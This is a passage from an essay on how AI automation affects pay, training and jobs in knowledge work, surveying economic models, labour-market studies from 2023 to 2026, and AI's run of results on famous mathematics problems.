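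The model applies only to payers who want the output. It doesn't cover a university that pays professors to teach and lets them do research on the side, or a funder who wants the country to have trained people.

### Objections to the model

In their published *Discussion* of the chapter, the economists Neil Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) don't accept that compute can replace everyone. Spectators watch sport to see human struggle and achievement, so a faster robot is no substitute for a runner. However, they also show that economic growth need not depend on people. If AI did enough kinds of work, the economy could grow without limit even while athletes remained human.

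They object more strongly to the claim that workers gain. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no compute, but the present economy is already partly automated. Moving from today's economy to full automation could lower total wages, even if workers are better off in both than they would be without machines. They also warn that the owners of AI might gain enough political power to stop paying workers what their work is worth.

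Scarce materials are another problem, because workers in a zone without AI still need land, metals and energy. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof fails if AI competes for these, but expects AI to help expand their supply. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss this weakness in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on the chapter. Benzell gives the example of a person who goes to the forest to make a tool and finds that machines have already taken the wood. Even so, he sees a 70% chance that average real wages will be higher a century after such AI arrives than they are now, and Fradkin about 80%. Benzell also sees a more than 90% chance that the labour share will fall very far, perhaps to 5–20%, but a less than 10% chance that it will fall below 1%. These are personal judgements, but they show that much of Restrepo's result concerns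 a limit that an economy might take centuries to approach.

Thompson and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the limit is near, the cost of compute. They cite a 2024 estimate that people would remain cheaper for decades at tasks computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That may be right for a bakery that would need cameras and a custom system to inspect its loaves. It doesn't apply to programming, where Borretti could already point to a $20 subscription. Knowledge work needs little new equipment, so I expect the cost barrier to fall there sooner than in most physical work.

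The objection to Restrepo's model that bears most directly on intellectual interests concerns self-fulfilment. As people's basic needs become easier to meet, they may look for work that lets them create or keep learning, and value doing the work as well as its product. Restrepo's model counts only the product, so it leaves out what people would lose if such work were completely automated. But the demand for this work comes from workers rather than customers. Meeting it takes either an employer, such as a university, that can pay less because people enjoy the work, or income from somewhere else.

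### Whether people will pay for a human

Imas argues that customers will keep wanting work done by people. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and now fewer than 2% do. Machines made food cheap, and because people could eat only so much, they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes account for more than 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for only about a quarter. If AI makes goods cheap, Imas expects people to spend more on what he calls the relational sector, where part of the value is that a person did the work. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and craftspeople.

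The sector could include jobs that are mostly automated. A doctor might leave the records, the insurance forms and even the diagnosis to AI, and still earn a living by explaining the result to patients who want to hear it from a person.

In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued a human-made print 44% more if it was the only copy than if there were many. For an AI-generated print the premium was 21%, apparently because people thought a machine could always make it again. In Borretti's terms, some buyers do put weight on a human maker. But art prints are a favourable case, and the experiment didn't test how much weight people would give to the author of a spreadsheet.

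Phil Trammell, an economist at the research organisation Epoch, acknowledged in the interview with Patel that spending could go either way, but he expects the human share to become negligible. He imagines a Mongolian centuries ago who expects machines to make horses, yogurt and yurts cheap, and concludes that people will spend all their money on singers. Richer societies instead invented thousands of other things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. The relational sector could also end up with a tiny share if AI keeps inventing products that need no people. Imas agreed that the prediction would fail if such products came fast enough.

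Restrepo's slides give another reason for caution about arts and sport. Even if everyone came to see some art form as infinitely valuable, it would support rising wages only for "a select few", because millions can watch the same performer.

The preference for a human maker protects some intellectual work much better than other work. A unique print gains value from being exclusive, but theorems, scientific papers and open-source programs are useful because everyone can have them, and most of their users never learn who made them. The relational argument is stronger for the parts of a scholar's job that involve other people, such as teaching, advising and public lectures, although how far students insist on a human teacher is a separate question. Mathematicians might then be paid to talk about mathematics but not to do it, as many lecturers already are.

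### How anyone becomes an expert

Even if experts remain in demand, someone has to train new ones. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that when a firm teaches skills that are useful everywhere, a rival can hire the trained worker and get the benefit. The usual solution is for novices to work in exchange for training. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano gives the example of law firms that bill clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. The lawyer earns less than that and learns the trade. If AI reviews the contracts, the lawyer no longer has that work to offer in exchange for training.

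*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) models two effects of AI on training. AI takes over simple work, which raises the skill level at which a novice becomes useful. It may also make fully trained people more productive, which gives novices more to learn and the firm more to gain from advanced trainees. Luis Rayo calls this "a race between the two" in Abraham Kim's Kellogg Insight article *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

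They measure the race with the *expertise leverage ratio*, R, which is the output of a fully trained person working with AI divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to do better than AI alone. In practice, the novice's output is roughly what AI produces by itself. If R is greater than e, about 2.72, a career is guaranteed to be viable, meaning that training someone is at least as profitable as it was before AI.

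The number comes from their earlier model of apprenticeship. A simplified version goes as follows. An expert produces X dollars of work a year. The novice has no money, so the firm keeps the novice's output until training ends after T years. The firm teaches gradually, because a novice who has learned everything will leave. At each moment, the novice must have enough left to learn to make staying worthwhile. If people discount the future at a rate r, a novice's yearly output after t years is

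x = Xe^(−r(T − t))

The value to the firm of all this work, in today's money, is

XTe^(−rT)

which is highest when T = 1/r. Putting that into the formula for x at the start of training gives X/e. This matches the "1/e rule" of Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*. The firm teaches the novice for free up to about 37% of an expert's output, and the novice earns the rest of the training by working.

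Suppose AI can do all work worth up to z dollars a year for almost nothing. If X/e is greater than z (equivalently, if R is greater than e), the novice's old starting point is still above what AI can do, and training lasts as long as before. Otherwise, the firm has to start the novice at z, so it has less knowledge left to sell, and training shortens to (ln R)/r years.

Suppose that before AI an expert produced $200,000 a year, and r is 20%. Training took five years and was worth about $368,000 to the firm, not counting any costs of bringing in the novice. In the cases below, AI changes what a novice and an expert can do.

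| AI alone, per year | Expert with AI, per year | R | Length of training | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $400,000 | 4 | 5 years | $736,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | 2 | 3.5 years | $347,000 |
| $180,000 | $200,000 | 1.1 | 6 months | $95,000 |

With a ratio of 4, training is worth twice as much to the firm as before. A ratio of 2 is below the threshold, so training is no longer guaranteed, but the firm loses only 6% and would almost certainly go on training people. At a ratio of 1.1, the career is in danger, because the firm won't take on a novice if recruiting them and training them to beat AI costs $100,000. Garicano also says in his slides, *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025), that the risk of collapse is greatest when onboarding costs are high.

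The threshold is therefore less abrupt than the number suggests, but the ratio could fall quickly. It depends on how much a trained person adds to AI, and in the limit Restrepo describes, that contribution approaches zero in some fields.

Training can also get worse while firms hire as many novices as ever. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models the whole economy instead of a single expert and novice. In this model, technology changes which experts novices work for, and so which skills they learn and later pass on.

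The apprenticeship model fits a law firm better than a mathematics department, because governments and universities pay for much of a doctoral student's training. A supervisor who needs students to run experiments or clean data has more reason to replace them with AI than one whose students work on their own problems. Tsimerman had a different reason for not taking students. He couldn't promise them a career. In the model, novices accept years of unpaid lessons and underpaid work because they expect to earn an expert's income later, so the arrangement also fails if that income looks doubtful.

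Rayo suggests that apprentices could agree to work for lower pay after training, that governments could subsidise them, or that universities could bring students to a higher level before they start work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that AI could provide realistic simulations for practice, which may teach faster than routine work did. It predicts that the loss of routine work will matter less in subjects where expertise is mostly theory, such as theoretical physics, than in those that people learn by doing, such as running a business. But trainees would go from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice", as the paper puts it, and those without money would need somebody else to pay.

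## Knowledge workers' jobs and pay since 2023

If employers can already get knowledge work more cheaply from machines, employment or pay should fall first in the jobs whose tasks AI does best. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists have about four years of records. They have found that pay has changed little and that employers are hiring fewer young people for some kinds of work, but they disagree about how much of the drop in hiring AI caused.

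### The American economy in late 2026

American unemployment fell to a low 4.0% in November 2026 because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than before.

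None of this points to AI in particular. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. Carl Weinberg, an economist quoted in the article, thinks firms would hire more if they could find the workers.

Goldman Sachs economists, trying to isolate AI's part, counted 208,000 layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026 that employers attributed to AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, compared with more than 1.5 million layoffs and dismissals nationwide in an ordinary month.

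The count misses companies that stop hiring or don't replace people who leave. It may also include cuts that would have happened anyway, since investors would probably rather hear about AI than about weak sales. It also varies widely from month to month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, recorded 38,579 cuts blamed on AI in May 2026, about 40% of that month's total, but only 1,265 in October. The firm's Andy Challenger has pointed out that companies may be spending the money for these roles on AI whether or not AI does the work. If so, people can lose their pay because of spending on AI before AI can do their jobs.

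In June, Goldman used its model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries AI affects. The bank finds the losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Goldman memo from late October that adds finance, telecoms and administrative services to the list. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment 319,000 above its trend since 2022, but those jobs are of little use to graphic designers and end when the buildings are finished.

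People who lose a job to AI seem to have a hard time finding another. Goldman's research found that their search takes about five weeks longer and that workers aged 35 and over suffer most (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). Few people have lost jobs to AI so far. Goldman's economists say that no wave of AI layoffs has arrived, but they expect larger effects after 2027 (Cameron 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

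### Young workers in exposed occupations

National totals can hide a large change in a small group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence of such a change, using records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The paper follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how susceptible their tasks are to language models, and compares employment in each group before and after ChatGPT's release.

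Overall employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The difference is much larger among workers aged 22 to 25, whose employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by about 19% relative to the rest, compared with 15% as of July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

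Firms hired fewer of these young workers but mostly didn't dismiss those they already had. People already in the jobs became less likely to leave, as did workers across the economy. The theory of apprenticeship would predict this if AI now does the simple work that novices used to exchange for training.

AI has barely affected salaries. Starting pay for young workers shows no clear relationship with exposure to AI, and the small pay differences among people who stayed in their jobs aren't limited to the young. However, the records cover only base pay, not the bonuses and shares that make up much of the income in some of the most exposed occupations.

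The strongest evidence that AI is responsible comes from how people use it. Anthropic publishes data on whether users of its model Claude hand over a task completely or work through it with Claude. Occupations where users more often hand over tasks lost more young workers, about 10% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations). The effect shrinks steadily with age and is close to zero for people over 50. Where people mostly work alongside the model, workers over 40 gained slightly. It's hard to see why high interest rates would produce this pattern.

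### Interest rates, over-hiring and other explanations

Around the time ChatGPT appeared, the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates, which it had begun doing in March 2022. Technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, and many offices had moved to remote work, which makes it harder to train juniors. Students whose schooling the pandemic had disrupted were also starting to graduate.

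Brynjolfsson and colleagues test these explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in the relevant way. The figures below are their results for workers aged 22 to 25, given as the change in employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. The ranges are approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the comparison holds constant | Relative change in jobs, percentage points | Range |
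|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates hardly matter, which isn't very surprising because the industries most sensitive to them include construction, where AI does little. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020, so it may understate the effect of the 2022 rate increases on office work. Leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference, and leaving out technology firms makes only a little, so over-hiring in the technology industry can't be the main cause.

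Education matters more, since comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the estimate, and with all three controls it could be zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the pandemic's effect on their schooling. Or AI may be best at the knowledge people learn at university, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. The payroll records can't settle this, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, which leaves little to compare the most exposed graduate jobs with.

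Exposed occupations were also moving differently from the least exposed ones before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 percentage points on them during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have lost about 30 since. Roughly the first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. But exposed occupations then lost another 17 points over more than three years, including a period when interest rates were falling.

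The sample is also unrepresentative, because its firms are larger than average and have more jobs exposed to AI. The American Community Survey, a government survey, shows a gap of only about 2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, with a range that includes zero, compared with about 13 in ADP's records. Government payroll data, however, point in the same direction as ADP's. Outside economists have raised several of these objections. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, both at Google, emphasise interest rates. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, find that remote work explains much of the link.

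The authors call their findings descriptive rather than causal, which seems right. A fair reading is that it has become harder for young people to enter these occupations, that AI is probably part of the reason, and that AI accounts for less than the 19% in the headline.

### Firms that adopted AI in Denmark

A better test compares firms that use AI with firms that don't. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) do this for Denmark, where researchers can follow every employee's monthly pay, hours and occupation in government records, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (earlier titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*). Late in 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, lawyers, accountants and teachers. They compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after the chatbots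 arrived.

"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found that AI chatbots had no effect on earnings, wages or recorded hours in Denmark up to December 2024, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. It also found no effect among people who used chatbots every day, among those who said they saved a lot of time, or in any of the 11 occupations studied, including ones where employers set wages individually.

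Their work did change. Among people whose employer encouraged chatbots and supplied its own version with training, 93% had used one at work, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users had entirely new tasks, such as checking AI's output, where the employer promoted chatbots, and about 8% did where it didn't. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

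Humlum and Vestergaard find that early-career jobs in occupations exposed to AI have declined in Denmark, as they have in the United States. If employers were replacing junior staff with the chatbots they had introduced, the decline should have been larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, but it was not.

This is the most serious challenge to the American evidence, but it doesn't refute it. Suppose advertising agencies' clients start writing their own copy with ChatGPT. Agencies would lose orders whether or not they used AI themselves, so comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss the loss. Firms that haven't adopted AI might also stop hiring because they expect to adopt it soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention problems of this kind with such comparisons. They also mention that firms choose whether to adopt, which makes the two groups harder to compare. The Danish records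 also stop 18 months before the American ones, and the American gap kept growing over that period.

### Freelance writing, translation and coding

Freelancers' clients come closest to Borretti's simple buyer, who compares a person's work with a machine's and picks the better deal. Freelancers have no long contracts, and a client who wants a product description buys only that, so any effect of automation should reach freelancers early.

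Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024) found in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* that after ChatGPT came out, writing and editing freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork got about 2% fewer jobs a month than freelancers in less affected fields, and earned about 5% less. A strong record on the site didn't protect freelancers from these losses. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu (2025) found in *Who Is AI Replacing?* that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, adverts for writing and coding jobs fell 21% more than adverts for work that involves more manual skill.

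Clients may have been cutting back on online freelancers anyway as the pandemic ended. Comparing different kinds of freelancer accounts for changes that affected all of them equally, but not for a slump that hit writing and coding harder. The fall in job adverts also doesn't directly measure lost income, because clients never fill some of the jobs they post.

Translators have faced competition from machines for longer. In *Lost in Translation*, Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American regions with faster and slower uptake of Google Translate. For each extra percentage point of use, translator employment grew about 0.7 points less. They estimate that without machine translation, the United States would have had about 28,000 more translating jobs by 2023. Most of this effect came before chatbots, when machine translation was far worse than it is now.

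These losses are modest compared with what the argument predicts, although they all come from the period up to 2023. They do support the idea that pay falls first where the payer wants only the output. Many people become commercial translators because they love languages, so a fall in demand for their work removes jobs that let people earn a living from an interest.

### Software developers

AI has improved most visibly at programming. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that the United States had about 1.66 million software developers in May 2023 and 1.69 million in May 2025. The survey pools several years of answers, so its estimates change slowly, but a collapse in employment would probably have shown up.

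Young developers have done much worse. In the first version of their study, from August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. For a while, though, their pay grew faster than that of older developers. One possible reason is that firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners. If a firm has two beginners earning $80,000 and $120,000, and the one earning $80,000 leaves and isn't replaced, average pay for beginners rises from $100,000 to $120,000 without anyone getting a raise.

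In Goldman's tracker, unemployment is now higher among young technology workers than among technology workers in general. That gap alone is weak evidence, because young people nearly always have higher unemployment, but the recent rise in young technology workers' unemployment is more informative.

The tax treatment of software development is another possible explanation. From 2022, American firms had to deduct software development costs over several years instead of all at once, which made developers more expensive. Congress reversed this for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap for exposed young workers as a whole has kept widening since. The tax rule is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though firms may not have reacted to the reversal yet.

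Undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, according to National Student Clearinghouse data that Business Standard reported in October. Over two years the programmes lost 18% of their undergraduates and 27% of their graduate students, while undergraduate numbers in all subjects rose slightly. Press reports blame AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. Foreign students, who fill a large share of graduate places in computing, also faced tighter visa rules in those years, so AI probably explains less of the graduate decline than of the undergraduate one.

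Since teaching income pays for much university research, this decline could also reduce the number of research posts. Computing departments have some protection, because they grew so fast before 2024 that many struggled to staff their classes. But the chance to pursue computer science research at a university still depends partly on 18-year-olds' beliefs about the job market, which could be wrong.

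### Research assistants and researchers

Economists often thank their research assistants by name in their papers, which makes junior research work easier to study. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) draws on 56,585 working papers from 24 series up to October 2026 and compares papers by the same economist that did and did not disclose using AI. Papers that disclosed AI use credited 0.548 more named assistants, a large difference given that papers without a disclosure averaged 0.83. The increase came entirely from papers that reported using AI for tasks such as coding and data work. Papers that mentioned AI only for writing credited no more assistants than others.

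Fourie's explanation resembles the case of the analyst whose cheaper reports attract more orders. AI cuts the hours an assistant needs for each piece of a study, but the economist may respond by attempting a bigger study. The papers that disclosed AI use were about a tenth longer, with most of the extra length in their appendices, which is consistent with bigger studies.

It's also possible that economists who keep careful records both thank more people and disclose more tools. Acknowledgements don't show how many hours anyone worked or what they earned, and only 468 of the 7,243 papers in the main comparison disclosed AI use. The evidence is clearer that economists haven't stopped using assistants. Among papers from universities, central banks and similar institutions, the share that credits any assistant stayed between 27% and 32% from 2022 to 2026, while the share that discloses AI use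 rose from zero to about one in six.

The papers' acknowledgements show how blurred the line between human and AI research assistants has become. Humlum and Vestergaard thank a person and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the same sentence for "excellent research assistance". Fourie's acknowledgements credit three AI models with drafting, editing, and help with code, and name no human assistant.

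Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 senior scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week. If scientists work about 50 hours a week, as American professors do, an employer who wanted only a fixed amount of research could now get it from six scientists instead of seven.

The scientists say they mostly put the time into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. When ideas and analysis take less work, experiments and checking become the bottleneck, which can raise demand for the people who do them. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not be good at yet still hold back discovery. But checking is itself knowledge work, and AI might learn to do it.

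These are the scientists' own estimates, and Google, which sells AI, employs most of the researchers who collected them. People can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them. In an early 2025 experiment by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a reason to be cautious about the scientists' estimates.

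In *Science at the Frontier*, OpenAI researchers Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific use of ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the model to criticise or refine it. Scientists asked for clarification, checking or changes after about a third of their requests, and more often when a task needed more expertise. Keen users probably joined the plan first, so other scientists may rely on AI even less.

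### Scientists' jobs, pay and budgets

This evidence doesn't directly show whether scientists and engineers are losing jobs or pay. The Danish survey included no scientists, and researchers' acknowledgements don't measure employment or pay. Funding cuts, rather than AI, could also explain much of any recent decline for American scientists. The federal government cancelled thousands of research grants in 2025, and several universities responded by admitting fewer doctoral students.

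Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* that if academics show that AI can do much of their work, politicians may conclude that research needs less money. Voters rarely defend research spending as they defend spending on health or the armed forces, because the benefits of research are hard to trace. Castellacci and colleagues think the politicians would be wrong, and cite a model by Grafström in which AI takes over some tasks but creates others, such as verifying its output, so that academics probably end up working more.

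Verification does seem necessary. An audit the same authors cite found that one in 277 medical papers contained an invented reference in the first weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. It's unclear whether funders will pay more for verification, since it's the least visible part of a scientist's work.

Scientists who use AI also appear to benefit from it. In a study of 41.3 million papers that Castellacci and colleagues describe, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. Able and well-funded scientists may have adopted AI sooner, which would explain part of the difference. The study also found that AI narrowed the range of topics scientists worked on by about 5% and reduced their engagement with one another by 22%. Scientists who value contact with their colleagues would lose something that salary figures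 don't measure.

### Whether AI makes research more satisfying

In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology disowned a paper that journalists and economists had cited widely, saying it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025). Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student there when the paper came out in November 2024, had reported that an AI tool greatly increased discoveries at a company's materials laboratory, and that 82% of its scientists were less satisfied with their work because the tool had taken over the creative part. These figures should not count as evidence either way.

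The remaining evidence is more mixed and mostly isn't about scientists. In the Danish survey, users whose employers encouraged chatbots were more likely to say the tools improved their job satisfaction. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025), in *The Cybernetic Teammate*, ran an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, many of them in research and development. Those who used AI to work on a new product reported more enthusiasm and less frustration than those who didn't. However, the experiment lasted only a day, so the results might reflect the novelty of the tool.

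In four online experiments with more than 3,500 people, Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues (2025) found that participants did better at writing and brainstorming tasks with AI. But when participants moved on to a different task without it, their interest in the work for its own sake dropped by about 11% and their boredom rose by about 20%. Short online tasks are very different from years of research, but the finding is relevant to anyone who alternates between work that AI does well and work they still have to do alone.

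Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, fear that researchers are changing from creators into curators, who stay responsible for work they no longer quite understand. They present this as a deliberately exaggerated opinion, without data. Such a change could affect scientists differently depending on which tasks they enjoy, and their average happiness would not show this. In 2026, someone who loves running experiments and hates writing grant applications could be delighted with AI, while someone who loves writing code could be miserable, even if neither has lost a job or any pay.

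### How recent the evidence is

Most of this evidence predates the systems that worry Harris, Hogg and Weinreich. The freelance studies cover the first months of ChatGPT, and the Danish records end in December 2024. Fourteen months later, Hogg reported that language models could carry out whole projects in astrophysics. The American payroll records end in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem. Firms also need time to reorganise their work around a new tool, and universities, with their tenured staff, need longer.

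Steady pay is also weaker evidence against the argument than it looks, because two explanations fit the figures up to 2026. If AI mainly complements knowledge workers, their pay should hold up or rise. But in Restrepo's model, a specialist's pay can also hold up until just before it collapses. The first explanation would look less likely if the pay of experienced workers in exposed occupations began to fall, or if the hiring gap spread to people in their thirties. Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish regular indicators from the payroll records, so such a change among American employees should be visible within months. Nobody has a comparable series on the spare time in which people might pursue intellectual interests.

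## Mathematics as a test case

Pure mathematicians have one of the freest jobs in knowledge work. Weinreich notes that even doctoral students choose their own problems as long as they write good papers. In 2026 AI reached research level in mathematics, earlier than in most sciences, partly because the subject needs no laboratory and a computer can check a proof. Weinreich adds that because people regard mathematics as incredibly difficult, a machine that does it looks capable of anything, and that a company can publish a theorem without giving away something it could have sold.

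If cheaper machine work ends pay for human work, mathematicians should be affected early. But universities employ them largely to teach, so if they keep their jobs, that will be weak evidence about chemists in company laboratories, whose employers want the results. If mathematicians lose their jobs, the argument that automation removes the economic basis for pursuing intellectual interests is stronger than the history of patronage suggests.

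### From ten research questions to the Riemann hypothesis

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians published First Proof, a set of ten research questions for AI systems to attempt. One of them was Martin Hairer, a winner of the Fields Medal, the subject's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize. Computational Complexity reported that month that Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no language model come up with a genuinely new idea.

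In *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, judges the ten questions closer to technical lemmas than to serious theorems. He cites a count by Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who found six to eight correct answers after combining everyone's attempts. The AI systems also produced a lot of nonsense, and OpenAI couldn't tell which of its own answers were right.

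In May an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old guess about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie one unit apart. On 7 July Ronnie Cheng, Shurui Liu and Guoxiong Gao posted a result that alarmed Weinreich more. Cheng had finished a combinatorics paper and, before releasing it, gave the same problem to an AI system called Danus, which solved it and wrote an equivalent proof without access to Cheng's. The paper was dense and specialised, like most published mathematics, so the experiment bore on mathematicians' ordinary work in a way that the famous problems do not.

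AI then began to resolve famous problems quickly. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that on 19 July an Anthropic employee announced that the company's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about when certain algebraic maps can be reversed. Five days later Terence Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told the International Congress of Mathematicians that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Howlett (2026), who reported the lecture in *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, wrote that a few months earlier any one of the summer's biggest results would have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job.

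In August, sceptics could still reasonably point out that none of AI's successes in mathematics had required a substantial new theory. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier on Security, 2026) divides those successes into counterexamples and known techniques that nobody had thought to apply to the problem. It ends with a guess that AI would learn to build theories "sooner rather than later".

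OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September, and in October its AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Harris had written in Boston Review in June that mathematicians who worry about becoming obsolete often imagine an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the point of no return.

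The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No human has read them all, and Alpöge estimated that a readable version would exceed 250,000 pages, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within a week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both with computer checks. Until people understand the proof, it is hard to say whether it contains the kind of new theory the sceptics were waiting for.

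With help from Claude and Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems, Pagel counted about three famous problems solved each year from 2015 to 2025, none with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. In April, Bessis had sketched a "nuclear scenario" in which a company spends billions on computing and within a year has a two-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He didn't expect it to happen quite like that, and it took about seven months.

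### What has happened to jobs and doctoral places

American mathematics was losing money and doctoral places before the unit distance result came out. Some mathematicians lost federal grants in 2025, and the White House proposed cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main source of grants for pure mathematics, by more than half. Congress refused most of that cut in January 2026, but many universities had already become cautious. Harris puts the loss at 200 doctoral places in mathematics in a single year and attributes it to cuts to graduate programmes. That is equal to about a tenth of the roughly 2,000 doctorates that American universities award each year in the mathematical sciences. AI can hardly be the main cause, because departments usually choose their new doctoral students between January and April, before the result came out.

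Other subjects show how far academic jobs can shrink for reasons other than AI proving theorems. The American Economic Association (2025) asks economics departments how many assistant professors they hire, and the American Historical Association counts job adverts. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur) reports a March 2025 survey of 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedical science. The survey asked how likely they were to stay in academia and how they had felt six months earlier, before the funding changes. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports a similar survey in mathematics from October 2026, with 268 respondents, mostly graduate students, from nearly 60 institutions.

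| Field | What changed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | Assistant professors hired per department fell from 0.81 to 0.69, then to an expected 0.52 | 2023–24 to 2025–26 |
| History | Adverts for tenured and tenure-track posts fell by 20% | 2024–25 |
| Biomedical science | The share likely to stay in academia fell by 22 percentage points | six months to March 2025 |
| Mathematics | Universities offered about 200 fewer doctoral places | year to mid-2026 |
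| Mathematics | About 70% of early-career researchers became less likely to stay in academia | mid-July to October 2026 |

Hiring in economics fell by more than a third in two years, for reasons unrelated to theorem-proving machines. Only the last row of the table comes after AI's big results. Budget cuts explain that row worst, because respondents were describing how their plans had changed over the previous couple of months, long after the cuts began. Only 9% had become more likely to stay, and 76% thought AI had made a tenured job harder to get.

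The 70% isn't comparable with the 22 points in biomedicine, because it counts every student whose chance of staying fell, whether from 90% to 80% or from 90% to 10%. If most of the changes were small, few people may leave. Worried people were probably also more likely to fill in the form. Established mathematicians were calmer, at least in July, before the Navier–Stokes result. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* is based on interviews with more than 20 people at that month's congress, including professors and students, and many were optimistic about their own work in the near term.

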